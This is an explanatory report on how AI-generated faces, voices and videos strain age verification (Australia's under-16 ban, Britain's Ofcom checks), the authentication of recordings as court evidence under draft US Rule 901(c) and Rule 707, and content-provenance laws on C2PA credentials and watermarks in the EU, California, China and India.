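Within days of the British deadline in July 2025, journalists reported that they had passed the face check on the chat service Discord by showing a video game character whose expressions they could control. In 2024, a reporter for the technology site 404 Media passed a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check with a picture of a British passport from a website that claimed to make fake identity documents with AI. Age checks that accept a photograph of a document have the same weakness. These cases show that such fakes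 can work, but not how many children use them.

A child can also ask an adult brother to sit in front of the camera, or borrow a parent's passport. Liveness checks and controls on injected video may stop the game character, but the brother will pass both because he is a live person in front of a real camera. The platform can catch him only by noticing later that someone is using the account the way a 13-year-old would. Other workarounds don't involve a picture, such as giving a false birth date or using a VPN to appear to be in a country without age checks.

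### Australia's first year

eSafety reports that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and blocked more than 310,000 others by early March. Meta alone counts 1.5 million teenagers' accounts affected in the first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. These are counts of accounts, and one child may have several, some long abandoned.

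Surveys show a much smaller change. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and three months afterwards. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, and the share who had used one in the past four weeks fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. Some of that use was lawful, because the children were not logged in to an account of their own.

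A separate survey of 898 parents suggested a larger fall in account ownership, from 49.7% to 31.3%. But parents may not know about their children's accounts. In the three-month study, the proportion of children using social media without their parents' knowledge rose from 23.3% to 33.3% of those who used it.

In June 2026 the British Medical Journal published a study in which 85% of a group of young Australians were still using restricted platforms. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) gives their ages as 12 to 17, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, gives 12 to 15. The difference matters because 16- and 17-year-olds are allowed accounts. Still, the 85% figure is close to the regulator's own.

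eSafety also asked the children who still had accounts how they had kept them, and they could choose several answers. Half (50.2%) said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or over. The check had got the age wrong for 18.2%. Only 12.0% had used a trick such as make-up or someone else's identity card, 10.9% had a parent's help, and 7.4% had used a VPN.

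The survey did not ask about generated faces. A child who had used one would probably have chosen the answer that covers make-up and borrowed cards. Even if everyone who chose that answer had used a generated face, which is very unlikely, they would make up only about one in 20 of the children surveyed. Generative AI has therefore played at most a small part in Australia's difficulties so far. *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, from Stanford FSI, whose university is eSafety's academic partner, also attributes the result to platforms that never checked ages rather than to clever teenagers. But children had little reason to fake a face when nobody was checking, and more of them will have a reason to try if platforms begin to check everyone.

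There is little evidence yet on whether the law reduces harm. Complaints to eSafety about cyberbullying and image-based abuse of under-16s did not change noticeably between early 2025 and early 2026, and most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. Most children who had accounts had kept them, so we can learn almost nothing from these results about what a well-enforced limit would do.

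### Fines and VPNs in Britain

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In December 2025 it fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million for failing to introduce adequate age checks. The fine shows that Ofcom will act against a site without proper checks, but it doesn't show how many children the checks keep out of other sites.

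Pornhub said in autumn 2025 that its British traffic had fallen by 77% since the deadline. Some of the lost visitors were probably adults who refused to prove their age, and some may have gone to sites that ignored the law. Visitors who used a VPN would also have disappeared from the British figures. Proton, a VPN company, reported that hourly sign-ups from Britain rose by more than 1,400% when the checks began. Neither company's figure separates children from adults, and many adults have reasons not to show their face to a pornography site.

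### Is a duty to take reasonable steps enough?

A regulator can often show that a platform is not trying, even without establishing any particular child's age. eSafety found that at least one platform invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check in case they had made a mistake. Others let children retake a face scan they had already passed, even after someone had reported the account. Some asked parents who reported their own child to prove the relationship, for instance with a lawyer's letter, but asked for less proof from someone vouching that a child was old enough.

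But the regulator also has to show that such failings amount to a breach. eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant says in her office's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* that proving a breach takes more than showing that some children still have accounts. In March 2026 her office was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement by the middle of the year. A bill proposed in June would let eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*.

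By October the government had raised the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$109.2 million, according to *澳大利亚准备起诉脸书、TikTok等五大平台，指控其违反未成年人社交媒体禁令* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Both that article and Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026) report that the communications minister then said she expected court action over all five platforms, which four companies own, and that the commissioner was using her new powers to prepare the case. The courts will decide what was reasonable.

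A duty of this kind can still work with inaccurate checks if a platform combines checks that fail for different reasons. Suppose a face scan wrongly passes 28% of 14-year-olds, and software that monitors account activity misses 30% of them. If the errors are independent, about 8% get past both. A second face scan helps much less, and it doesn't help at all if a child reuses the same generated face.

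If nobody could tell generated faces from real ones, a platform could follow every recommended step of a face check and still admit any child who had the right software. The duty to check ages would then be effective only if the regulator stopped accepting face checks. Ofcom could do this without new legislation, because a method that children routinely defeat is not robust in real-world conditions. In Australia, eSafety could argue that face checks were no longer a reasonable step because they had stopped working.

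Either argument is harder to win without a required level of accuracy, because a platform can reply that its competitors use the same software. Regulators could strengthen their case by publishing a minimum standard, as NIST does for liveness checks, and including generated faces in the test, though they would have to revise the standard often. Even then, it would do little about the half of Australian account holders whom no platform had asked about their age. For them, the urgent step is to require an age check when someone opens an account, which most of the platforms had not done by March 2026.

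### Privacy and proof of age without a name

To keep children out, a site has to check its adult visitors too. An adult who shows her license to a pornography site creates a record that could embarrass her or expose her to blackmail, and the company that holds it may not keep it safe. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that attackers who broke into a contractor's system may have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents, many of them sent in to appeal decisions about age. A high threshold for face scans increases this risk because it sends more young adults to the document check.

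Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, argued before the High Court in November 2026 that the Australian law infringes the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution. Reddit also objected on privacy grounds. Its lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). The communications minister replied outside the court that Australian children have a right to be free from harm.

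Age tokens address much of the privacy objection. The European Commission published the design of an age-checking app in July 2025 and began testing it with Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain. A user proves her age to an issuer, for example with an electronic identity card. The issuer signs a token stating that she is over 18, without her name or birth date, and her phone stores it. When a site requires proof of age, her phone sends the token and the site checks the signature. The site's operator learns only that she is over 18, and the issuer does not learn which site she visited.

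The app uses each signed statement only once, so sites cannot recognise the user by a repeated signature. Like the signed credentials in digital identity wallets, these statements would still work if nobody could tell a generated face from a real one, provided the issuer had not relied on a selfie.

But tokens do not stop children from using an adult's proof of age. A boy who knows the code to his mother's phone can present her token as easily as she can. The privacy protection also makes sharing harder to detect, because a site that cannot link two tokens to one person has no way to tell whether one adult has supplied tokens to an entire class. The issuer could limit how many tokens each adult receives in a day. A low limit would stop large-scale sharing but inconvenience adults who visit many sites, and even one token a day would be enough for an adult to help a younger brother open an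 account.

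## Recordings as evidence in court

A court can examine a recording far more thoroughly than a website can examine a selfie. Both sides usually see it before trial, and they can hire experts and question whoever produced it. But American courts require very little proof that a recording is genuine before a jury sees it, a standard that carried little risk when few litigants could make a convincing fake.

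### What a court requires

Before a party can show a video to a jury, it has to authenticate the video, which means giving some reason to believe that the video is what the party says it is. In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for this. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the video is genuine. If the party meets that standard, the jury sees the video and decides whether it is genuine, even if the judge is not convinced.

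The most common way to authenticate a recording is to call a witness with knowledge, such as someone who was present and says that the video accurately shows what happened. Someone who knows a speaker's voice can identify it on a recording. The party offering the recording can also rely on distinctive details, such as a room or a tattoo, or show that a surveillance system produces accurate footage. Under Rule 902, some items, such as newspapers, need no authenticating witness.

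Lawyers also use the chain of custody, a record of who held an item from collection to trial. A police officer might testify that she copied footage from a shop's recorder and stored it where nobody else could change it. A gap in the chain usually doesn't keep the footage out of evidence. The other side can point out the gap, and the jury decides how much it matters.

The standard is low because it is only the first check. The opponent can still cross-examine the witness or call an expert, and the jury can reject the video. But in *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Capra (2024) identifies the risk that a court will accept a deepfake as authentic under such a low standard. Capra is the reporter, or chief drafter, for the committee that recommends changes to the federal evidence rules.

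### How an honest witness can vouch for a fake

An oath discourages witnesses from lying but does not prevent sincere mistakes. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 case in a Virginia federal court, the defendant said that the voice in a recorded phone call was not his and that the recording was a deepfake. The court accepted the recording because a person who knew his voice identified it as his, according to papers published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026).

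That witness may have been honest, but a good voice clone sounds like the real person to people who know him, so she would probably have recognised the voice either way. Suppose she would identify a genuine recording 98% of the time and a cloned one 90% of the time. Her testimony would satisfy Rule 901, but if the judge initially thought the recording was equally likely to be real or fake, it should raise the judge's estimate that the recording is real only from 50% to about 52%.

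An eyewitness can make a similar mistake about a video. If a forger changes one detail of a real scene, the witness will recognise the street and the people, but may not remember the altered detail well enough to object. The file's metadata, such as its recorded date and device, may not reveal the change either. Delfino (2025), a law professor who has proposed reforms to the committee, argues that witness testimony and metadata checks may both be insufficient to detect AI manipulation.

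### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

The committee has been considering deepfakes since 2023 and has drafted a new Rule 901(c). The draft sets out two steps for a party who claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an exhibit.

An opponent who claims that a recording is fabricated must first present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The proponent meets the same low standard today to show that a recording is authentic. If the opponent says only that the video might be a deepfake, the challenge fails and the court does not investigate further.

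If the opponent succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic. The judge decides this herself instead of asking whether a jury could find the exhibit authentic. According to the committee's draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at this stage, because the witness may sincerely believe that a deepfake is real.

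The draft also covers exhibits that normally need no witness under Rule 902. A party challenging an exhibit must give reasonable notice before trial unless the court excuses the lack of notice, for instance because the other side first produced the video during trial. The draft applies only to generative AI, so a party could not use it to challenge security footage because someone had sharpened the picture with software that doesn't use generative AI.

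Capra revised the draft in a memo dated 15 September 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the rule would not apply when a party offers a deepfake in order to prove that it is one, as a fraud prosecutor might. An exhibit that satisfies the judge would also remain open to attack in front of the jury. Capra proposed listing facts that could support the opponent's first showing:

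- missing or unusual metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression marks
- a copy offered without the original file
- gaps in the chain of custody that gave someone a chance to tamper
- faults in the sound or its synchronisation
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools
- independent evidence that contradicts the exhibit

### A disputed video of a crash

In a hypothetical case, a van hits a cyclist at a junction. The cyclist sues and offers a phone video, sent by a friend, in which the van drives through a red light. The driver says the light was green and that someone used AI to change its colour in the video. A passer-by who saw the crash testifies that the video looks right to her.

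Under the current rule, her testimony is enough to let the jury see the video. The driver can present his evidence of fabrication, but it will normally affect only how much the jury trusts the video.

Under the draft, it is not enough for the driver to point out that AI can change the colour of a light. But suppose he produces the city's signal log, which shows a green light at that time, and shows that the friend has only a compressed copy of the video. A reasonable person could then find that someone altered the video, so the cyclist has to prove that it is probably authentic. The passer-by's testimony would not ordinarily be enough. The cyclist might instead produce a backup of the video made minutes after the crash, or footage from a nearby shop.

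| The driver's evidence | The judge's own estimate that the video is authentic | Rule 901 today | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Only the claim that it could be fake | Not needed | Jury sees it | Jury sees it |
| Signal log and missing original | 40% | Jury sees it | Judge excludes it |
| Signal log and missing original | 60% | Jury sees it | Jury sees it |

The draft therefore changes the result only when the opponent has actual evidence of fabrication and the proponent cannot overcome it. This protects the driver if the video is fake, but the cyclist may lose her best evidence if the video is genuine and the signal log is wrong.

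A flawless fake is harder to challenge at the first step. If the recording has plausible metadata and nothing else contradicts it, the only evidence against it may be the driver's sworn statement that the light was green. The draft does not clearly settle whether that statement is enough. If it is, a dishonest opponent can force an inquiry by lying under oath, but if it isn't, the rule offers no protection against the most convincing fakes.

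The draft also depends on somebody being there to object. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice, create a threatening message and obtain a restraining order against him. Judges often issue temporary orders after hearing only the person who asks for protection, so he might not hear the recording until the order was in force.

### Evidence that is openly AI-generated

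The committee has also proposed Rule 707, which covers evidence openly presented as AI output. For example, a prosecutor might offer a facial recognition match through the testimony of an officer who ran the program but does not know how it works. The match is authentic because the program produced it, but it may be wrong.

If an expert made the same comparison, Rule 702 would require the proponent to show that the expert had used reliable methods and applied them properly. A proponent might avoid that test by offering the program's answer without an expert. The version published for comment in August 2025 would apply Rule 702's reliability standards to such "machine-generated evidence", except for the output of simple scientific instruments (quoted in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*).

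Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee's May 2026 revision refers to artificial intelligence instead and requires advance notice. It also ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its answer, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional cases. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives convincing validation tests as an example.

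Neither rule can replace the other. Rule 707 would not help the van driver, because the cyclist offers her video as a camera recording, not as the output of an AI system. A defendant misidentified by a facial recognition program would get no help from Rule 901(c), because he would not be claiming that anyone had fabricated the match.

### The October 2026 meeting

In May 2026 the committee decided not to send either draft out for public comment. Judge Jesse Furman, its chair, reported that few courts had had to deal with deepfakes so far. The committee wanted to keep a version of Rule 901(c) ready in case it was needed, and to hear from technical experts in the autumn.

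It met in Boston on 15 October and began with a panel on deepfakes. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. She said that each company runs its own watermarking system and that none will ever be completely reliable. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media, and that making such output now takes little time or money. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) also reported the two companies' warnings.

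Both panelists know the technology well, but Anderson was making a prediction, and researchers have improved detection software's performance on some generators by retraining it. For a court, whether a detector's score is reliable enough for the kind of file in dispute matters more than whether detection will always be impossible. A score of "86% likely fake" may partly reflect compression or poor lighting, and a jury can't easily tell whether it does.

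Both rules are still drafts. Five days after the meeting, Brinsa described Rule 901(c) as an unapproved working draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project amid concern about burdens on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. Rule 901(c) could have taken effect in December 2028 at the earliest if the committee had sent it out for comment in May. Furman thought it was reasonable to delay the rule by a year to get it right.

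### What fifteen judges reported

The committee's reluctance rests partly on a survey. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked federal trial and bankruptcy judges whether any litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Of the 931 who responded (45% of those asked), 15 said yes. Ten of them had seen one such challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28.

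Some of these may not have involved deepfakes. The researchers could trace four cases. One was a dispute about a zoomed-in clip, and in another the expert report arrived too late for the court to consider. None of the four produced a ruling on how to decide whether a recording is a deepfake.

The survey counts only challenges, so it also misses fakes that nobody noticed and fakes that led someone to settle before a judge heard about them. It does not cover state courts, which handle most family disputes and protective orders. According to Brinsa, a Virginia state judge has called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images. Judge Erica Yew of California told NBC News that she knew of no central place where courts could report such evidence.

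The judges also disagreed about whether a new rule was needed. Among those who had never handled a deepfake challenge, 55% wanted the authentication rules amended, compared with five of the 15 who had. Fifteen judges are too few to show that experience changes judges' minds, but their answers give little support to the idea that judges who have handled these challenges want the rules amended. Of the judges without that experience, 82% said they would require some initial showing from the challenger, as the draft would.

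One judge's response led the researchers to *United States v. Hernandez*. An informant in Texas had given the government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later had that case dismissed, and the court record did not explain why. The facts became public only in January 2026, when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

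Nothing in the record shows that anyone used AI to make the false evidence, but the case shows that a fake can do serious harm even if nobody disputes its authenticity. Neither the current Rule 901 nor the draft would have prevented the indictment, because grand juries, which decide whether to indict, do not have to follow the ordinary rules of evidence. Only the investigators could have caught the fake at that stage, by checking the recording before they relied on it.

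### Judges, lawyers and law students as detectors

Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports a study of whether lawyers and judges are better than other people at recognising fakes. The researchers asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated.

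Overall, participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance. With images and audio they did about as well as someone guessing, and with video and text they did worse. They were too ready to accept generated images and audio as genuine and to dismiss genuine video and text as fake. Participants with legal training did no better. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since participants were most confident about the type of media they judged worst.

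Other studies, such as *Sure Enough to Share?*, have found that people do better than chance at telling real recordings from fakes. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier used only 28 items of four types, so a few unusually good fakes or odd-looking real clips could have pushed average accuracy below chance. Their finding that legal training gave no advantage is more useful, because everyone judged the same items.

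At trial, unlike in the study, a judge can also ask where a video came from, and a witness may contradict it. The results therefore don't show that courts will get half their cases wrong. But they still show that a judge should not decide the second step of Rule 901(c) by watching the video and trusting her impression.

### Fakes that courts caught and claims they rejected

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted a video in which a witness appeared to support them. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the witness spoke in a monotone, that her mouth did not match her words, and that she barely resembled the same woman in another video. The metadata of one suspect video named an iPhone 6, although the plaintiffs' account required features found only on much newer phones. In 2025 the judge dismissed the whole case as punishment.

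That penalty may deter other people, but the fake was a poor one, and a better forgery might have succeeded. Kolakowski remained suspicious of other exhibits but said that the court lacked the time, money and expertise to determine whether they were authentic.

People have also dismissed recordings as fake in court without evidence. In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that made the video and could not establish the file's history. The defendant argued that the video might be a deepfake but offered no evidence that anyone had altered it.

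The Iowa Supreme Court upheld his conviction on 9 October 2026. Brown (2026) explains in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that the court considered the woman's detailed testimony sufficient to authenticate the video and treated the deepfake claim as speculation. The court reached the same result that the first step of Rule 901(c) would produce, but without a new rule.

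New York's highest court took a different approach in *Matter of M.S.*, decided four to three in February 2026. Videos in a family court case appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The majority held that nobody had properly authenticated them. The furniture in the videos matched the real room, but that was not enough, because people who make deepfakes often start with real pictures of real places. The majority also noted that a man who had possessed the videos had technical skill.

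The majority was right that a matching room is now weaker evidence that a recording is authentic. But applied strictly, the same reasoning would have excluded the Iowa video, since a forger with pictures of the bedroom and the tattoo could have copied both. The dissenting judges objected that anyone could now call a recording a deepfake without evidence and leave the other side to disprove it. One of them, Judge Singas, cited draft Rule 901(c) as a better approach.

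Her objection describes the liar's dividend, the advantage a dishonest person gains from being able to dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Even in Iowa, the defendant could suggest to the jury, without evidence, that the video was fake. The study's participants were too ready to dismiss genuine videos, so such an argument may persuade some jurors.

The committee's draft note leaves this problem mostly to existing law. Judges can exclude evidence that would mainly confuse the jury. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court approved a judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily people can fake text messages, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. Judges can also stop lawyers from making accusations without evidence. In 2021, a New York federal court overturned a verdict because a lawyer had baselessly told the jury that the plaintiff's videos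 were "manufactured".

### Should the burden of proof move?

Lawyers disagree about whether courts need a new rule. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, LCJ urged the committee to begin with that question for both drafts.

The law professor Edward Cheng argues that existing rules are enough. He says jurors trust videos because fakes have been rare, and that if fakes become common, jurors will trust videos less and rely more on the person who presents them. Jurors also put too much faith in eyewitnesses, yet courts generally handle that problem with cross-examination, experts and occasional jury instructions. Jonathan Mayer, the Justice Department's former chief AI officer, told NBC News that his colleagues had generally concluded that existing law was sufficient, though they prepared for that to change.

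Capra replies in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that fakes could deceive many juries before public expectations adjust. General suspicion also does not help a jury work out which video is fake. If jurors learn to doubt every recording, they will doubt the woman in Iowa as well as the forger.

His main argument for the second step is that judges should be better at keeping fakes out because they see many disputed exhibits, while most jurors see very few. Judges already screen expert testimony in a similar way. The study weakens this argument, since judges and lawyers were no better than others at spotting fakes. A better reason to give the judge the decision is that she can order a party to produce the original file and can hear an expert before the jury sees anything. A juror who has watched a vivid video may also find it hard to disregard, even after learning that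 it is probably false.

Iowa's courts already apply something like the first step, but judges elsewhere have been inconsistent. Among survey respondents with relevant experience, eight had required an initial showing and nine had not. A written rule would mainly help in courts inclined to follow New York. The second step would change the law more, and too few cases have been decided so far to say how often it would exclude fake or genuine evidence.

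Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would make the first step easier for the opponent, who would have to identify a "specific, articulable basis" for believing that AI had generated or materially altered the evidence. The proponent would then have to prove that it was probably authentic. This would help someone who faces a flawless fake and can explain why it must be false but has little proof. It would also make unfounded challenges easier, so honest people would more often have to pay for experts.

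Since August 2025, Louisiana has instead required lawyers in its civil courts to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. A judge can enforce this duty by asking what the lawyer did to check a video, without deciding whether it is fake. A careful lawyer would ask for the original file and find out who had held it. But a client with a good fake can still deceive her, and the duty does not cover people who represent themselves.

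### Who holds a file's history

If watching a video reveals little, courts have to rely more on its history. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight warning signs in Capra's list concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. The others concern the file's records or outside evidence. He argues that this favours whoever keeps those records.

In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man sued after a confrontation with security guards at a Las Vegas casino. He claimed that the casino's footage and police body camera video contained faked speech, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the picture. The police submitted a declaration from their video system's administrator, and the casino submitted a forensic analyst's report. He had no expert to answer them. The judge watched the footage, found no sign of alteration and rejected his claim.

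The judge may well have been right, since a jolt is weak evidence of a deepfake. But the plaintiff could not have examined the recording systems himself. In *United States v. Martinez*, a defendant claimed that wiretap recordings were fabricated and asked to inspect the original equipment, but a California federal court refused. Courts have good reason to reject speculative requests, but someone the police had framed might need that access to find his first piece of evidence.

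Private people who offer a recording, by contrast, may have only a copy. A threatening video received through a messaging app, for example, may be compressed and lack its original metadata. The sender has the original but is unlikely to produce it. The woman in *Amyda* was in a similar position. Under the draft, her attacker might have used the missing original and the unknown chain of custody to force her side to prove that the video was probably authentic.

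A missing original is also poor evidence of fabrication, because many genuine videos lack one. Suppose private people offer 1,000 genuine videos and 20 fakes, and that 70% of the genuine videos and 90% of the fakes lack an original file. Of the 718 videos without originals, 700 (97%) would be genuine. If a missing original alone satisfied the first step, nearly everyone who had to meet the higher standard would be offering a genuine video.

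The best way to meet that standard is often a forensic examination of the device that made the recording. The digital forensics expert Lars Daniel, whose work the committee considered, explains that a genuine photograph is normally stored with thousands of others and has matching system records, backups and location data. That evidence is much harder to fake than a single picture. But an examination costs money, and someone has to hand over a phone that may contain years of private messages. Even then, a forger can photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen, and the phone will record it as a new photograph.

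Canada's evidence law already gives businesses an advantage of this kind. The Canada Evidence Act sets a low bar for authenticating electronic documents, much as Rule 901 does. If a business outside the dispute stored the document in the ordinary course of its work, the Act also presumes that the record-keeping system is reliable unless there is evidence to the contrary. This saves time with bank statements and phone logs, but a tenant who recorded her landlord on her own phone gets no similar presumption.

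American judges could reduce the imbalance without waiting for a new rule. They could require police and companies to produce original files and access logs once an opponent gives a specific reason to doubt a recording, and appoint a neutral expert when one side cannot afford its own. They could also refuse to treat missing metadata as suspicious when a messaging app would normally have removed it. The National Center for State Courts already advises judges to ask where a suspect exhibit came from, who had access to it, whether anyone has altered it and what else supports it. A private person can often answer those questions with ordinary evidence, such as a message she sent to a friend on the day she received a disputed video.

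## Laws that require content to carry its origin

A judge who doubts a video has to reconstruct its history from phones, backups and witnesses. To keep that history with the file, several governments now require companies that make image, video and audio generators to attach a record of origin to whatever their software produces. California will soon impose a similar duty on camera makers. The record can be digitally signed data stored in the file or a signal hidden in the picture or sound.

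### From the camera to the viewer

Content Credentials are signed records that follow C2PA, an open standard named after the coalition of technology and media companies that maintains it. Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports the standard. The camera's software records details such as the camera's model, the time, and the fact that a camera captured the picture. It adds a cryptographic hash of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single pixel, and then signs the whole record with a private key stored in the camera.

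When a picture editor crops and brightens the photograph, the camera's hash no longer matches the image. Editing software that supports the standard therefore adds a new record with its own signature. This record lists the edits, includes the camera's record and gives a hash of the new version. A reader's app checks the latest signature, recalculates the hash and can show the earlier steps.

The app also has to decide whether to trust the signer, since anyone can create a key. Each signer has a certificate, in which an authority confirms who controls the key, and the app checks whether that authority is on a list of trusted ones. heise online's *Photo news* compares this to the padlock in a web browser, which also relies on certificates that their issuers can revoke. A time stamp can show that a picture was signed before the camera's certificate expired, so the picture can keep its credentials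 after that date.

An image generator can attach the same kind of record, with a statement that AI made the picture.

### Signals hidden in the picture

Signed data disappear if someone takes a screenshot, but a watermark may survive because it is in the pixels themselves. The generator adds it by making many tiny changes that follow a secret pattern. People can't see the changes, but a detector that has the pattern can measure how well a picture fits it. Google reported in 2025 that it had put its SynthID watermark into more than ten billion images and video frames.

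Suppose a generator hides the same 64 bits, each a 0 or a 1, in every picture. The detector will also read 64 bits from an unmarked picture, and about half of them will match the hidden bits by chance. If the detector reports a watermark whenever at least 48 bits match, it will wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 26,000. A platform that receives 100 million unmarked pictures a day would mislabel about 3,900 of them.

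Compression and editing damage the signal. If each bit in a damaged picture still has a 75% chance of being right, the detector misses about 43% of such pictures. Requiring 52 matches instead of 48 would cut the false labels to about 23 a day but raise the share of missed pictures to 84%. Real watermarks use better codes, but their designers face the same trade-off between false labels and misses.

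### What a record can prove

A valid signature on the flood picture shows that a device with a trusted key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. This supports the photographer's claim that the picture came from her camera, but it doesn't prove that the flood happened. Someone could point the same camera at a screen showing a generated flood, and the camera would sign the result.

A watermark is evidence that a particular generator made or altered a picture. A missing signature or watermark proves nothing, because most cameras don't sign, many generators don't mark their output, and records often get lost when people share files.

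Labelling generated media is harder than certifying captured media, because the people most likely to cause harm, such as scammers, will try to remove the label. Honest photographers want to keep their signatures, which scammers can't forge without a trusted key. A signature can therefore help a photographer even if few cameras add one, but viewers can infer very little from a missing label until nearly every generator and platform takes part.

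### Who has to act

The four main laws place duties on different parties.

| | Makers of generators | People who publish the output | Platforms | Camera makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Hidden mark | Visible label on deepfakes, if used professionally | No labelling duty under Article 50 for merely hosting | None |
| California | Hidden disclosure and a free checking tool | None | Large ones must detect and show records from January 2027 | Signed or similar record, on by default, from 2028 |
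| China | Visible and hidden labels | Must declare generated content | Must check and label | None |
| India | Visible label and, where feasible, hidden data | Must declare it on large social media | Large social media must check and label | None |

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required the makers of new generators to mark audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise the output as artificial. The July 2026 amendments gave systems already on the market until 2 December, according to Reed Smith (2026). Article 50's duty to label deepfakes visibly began in August for everyone it covers, but someone who makes a fake for purely private reasons is exempt. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

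Under the Commission's final guidelines, whether content is a deepfake depends mostly on how it looks. A photorealistic portrait of an invented person counts as a deepfake because such a person could plausibly exist. A studio therefore has to disclose an AI-generated actor like Tilly Norwood, but usually not an AI-generated background. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the disclosure duty doesn't cover content that defies physics or shows a lifeform unknown to biology.

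The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains how to comply, and says that regulators will focus on whether the companies that sign it keep their commitments. According to CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content*, the first draft combined signed data, watermarks and sometimes logs because no single method was good enough. According to Freshfields, the final version requires companies to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They could, for example, build a shared detector or add a public signpost to the right company's detector. Until then, someone with a suspicious picture may have to try each company's detector in turn.

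California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It originally covered only generators with more than a million monthly users and required them to offer a visible label (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). An amendment, SB 1000, removed the user threshold and the visible-label requirement on 30 September. The law requires a hidden disclosure that gives the company's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), the disclosure must also state whether the system created or altered the content. The law does not cover generated text.

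From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users will have to look for these records and show people what they contain. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the final wording, which also forbids platforms to knowingly strip the records where they can technically avoid it. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state in 2028 or later to record their make, model and the time by default, as far as technically feasible, though users can turn the record off.

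California is the only one of the four to require records for captured media. In Surden's terms, the difficulty of faking a recording was a latent constraint, and the state is replacing it with one that somebody has to build.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A platform that ignored one duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted one violation a day, a small sum for a large company. It would owe far more if the court counted every unlabelled file as a violation.

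China's measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require platforms to label files by how certain it is that AI generated them. A platform labels a file as generated if its hidden data show that AI made it, as possibly generated if only the uploader says so, and as suspected if neither applies but the platform finds other traces of AI. This is more honest than a single label, but the last category depends on detection software, which makes errors. Users can also ask the company behind a generator for a file without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The company must then keep a log for at least six months.

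In February 2026, India amended its rules for online services to require labels on synthetic pictures, video and sound that people could mistake for a real person or event. The government dropped an earlier proposal that the label cover at least 10% of the picture. Large social media companies must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled fakes can lose its legal protection against claims over what users post.

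### Whether platforms show the labels

In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates deception online, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled about 30% of them. That October, The Washington Post uploaded one AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in a description that they had to open.

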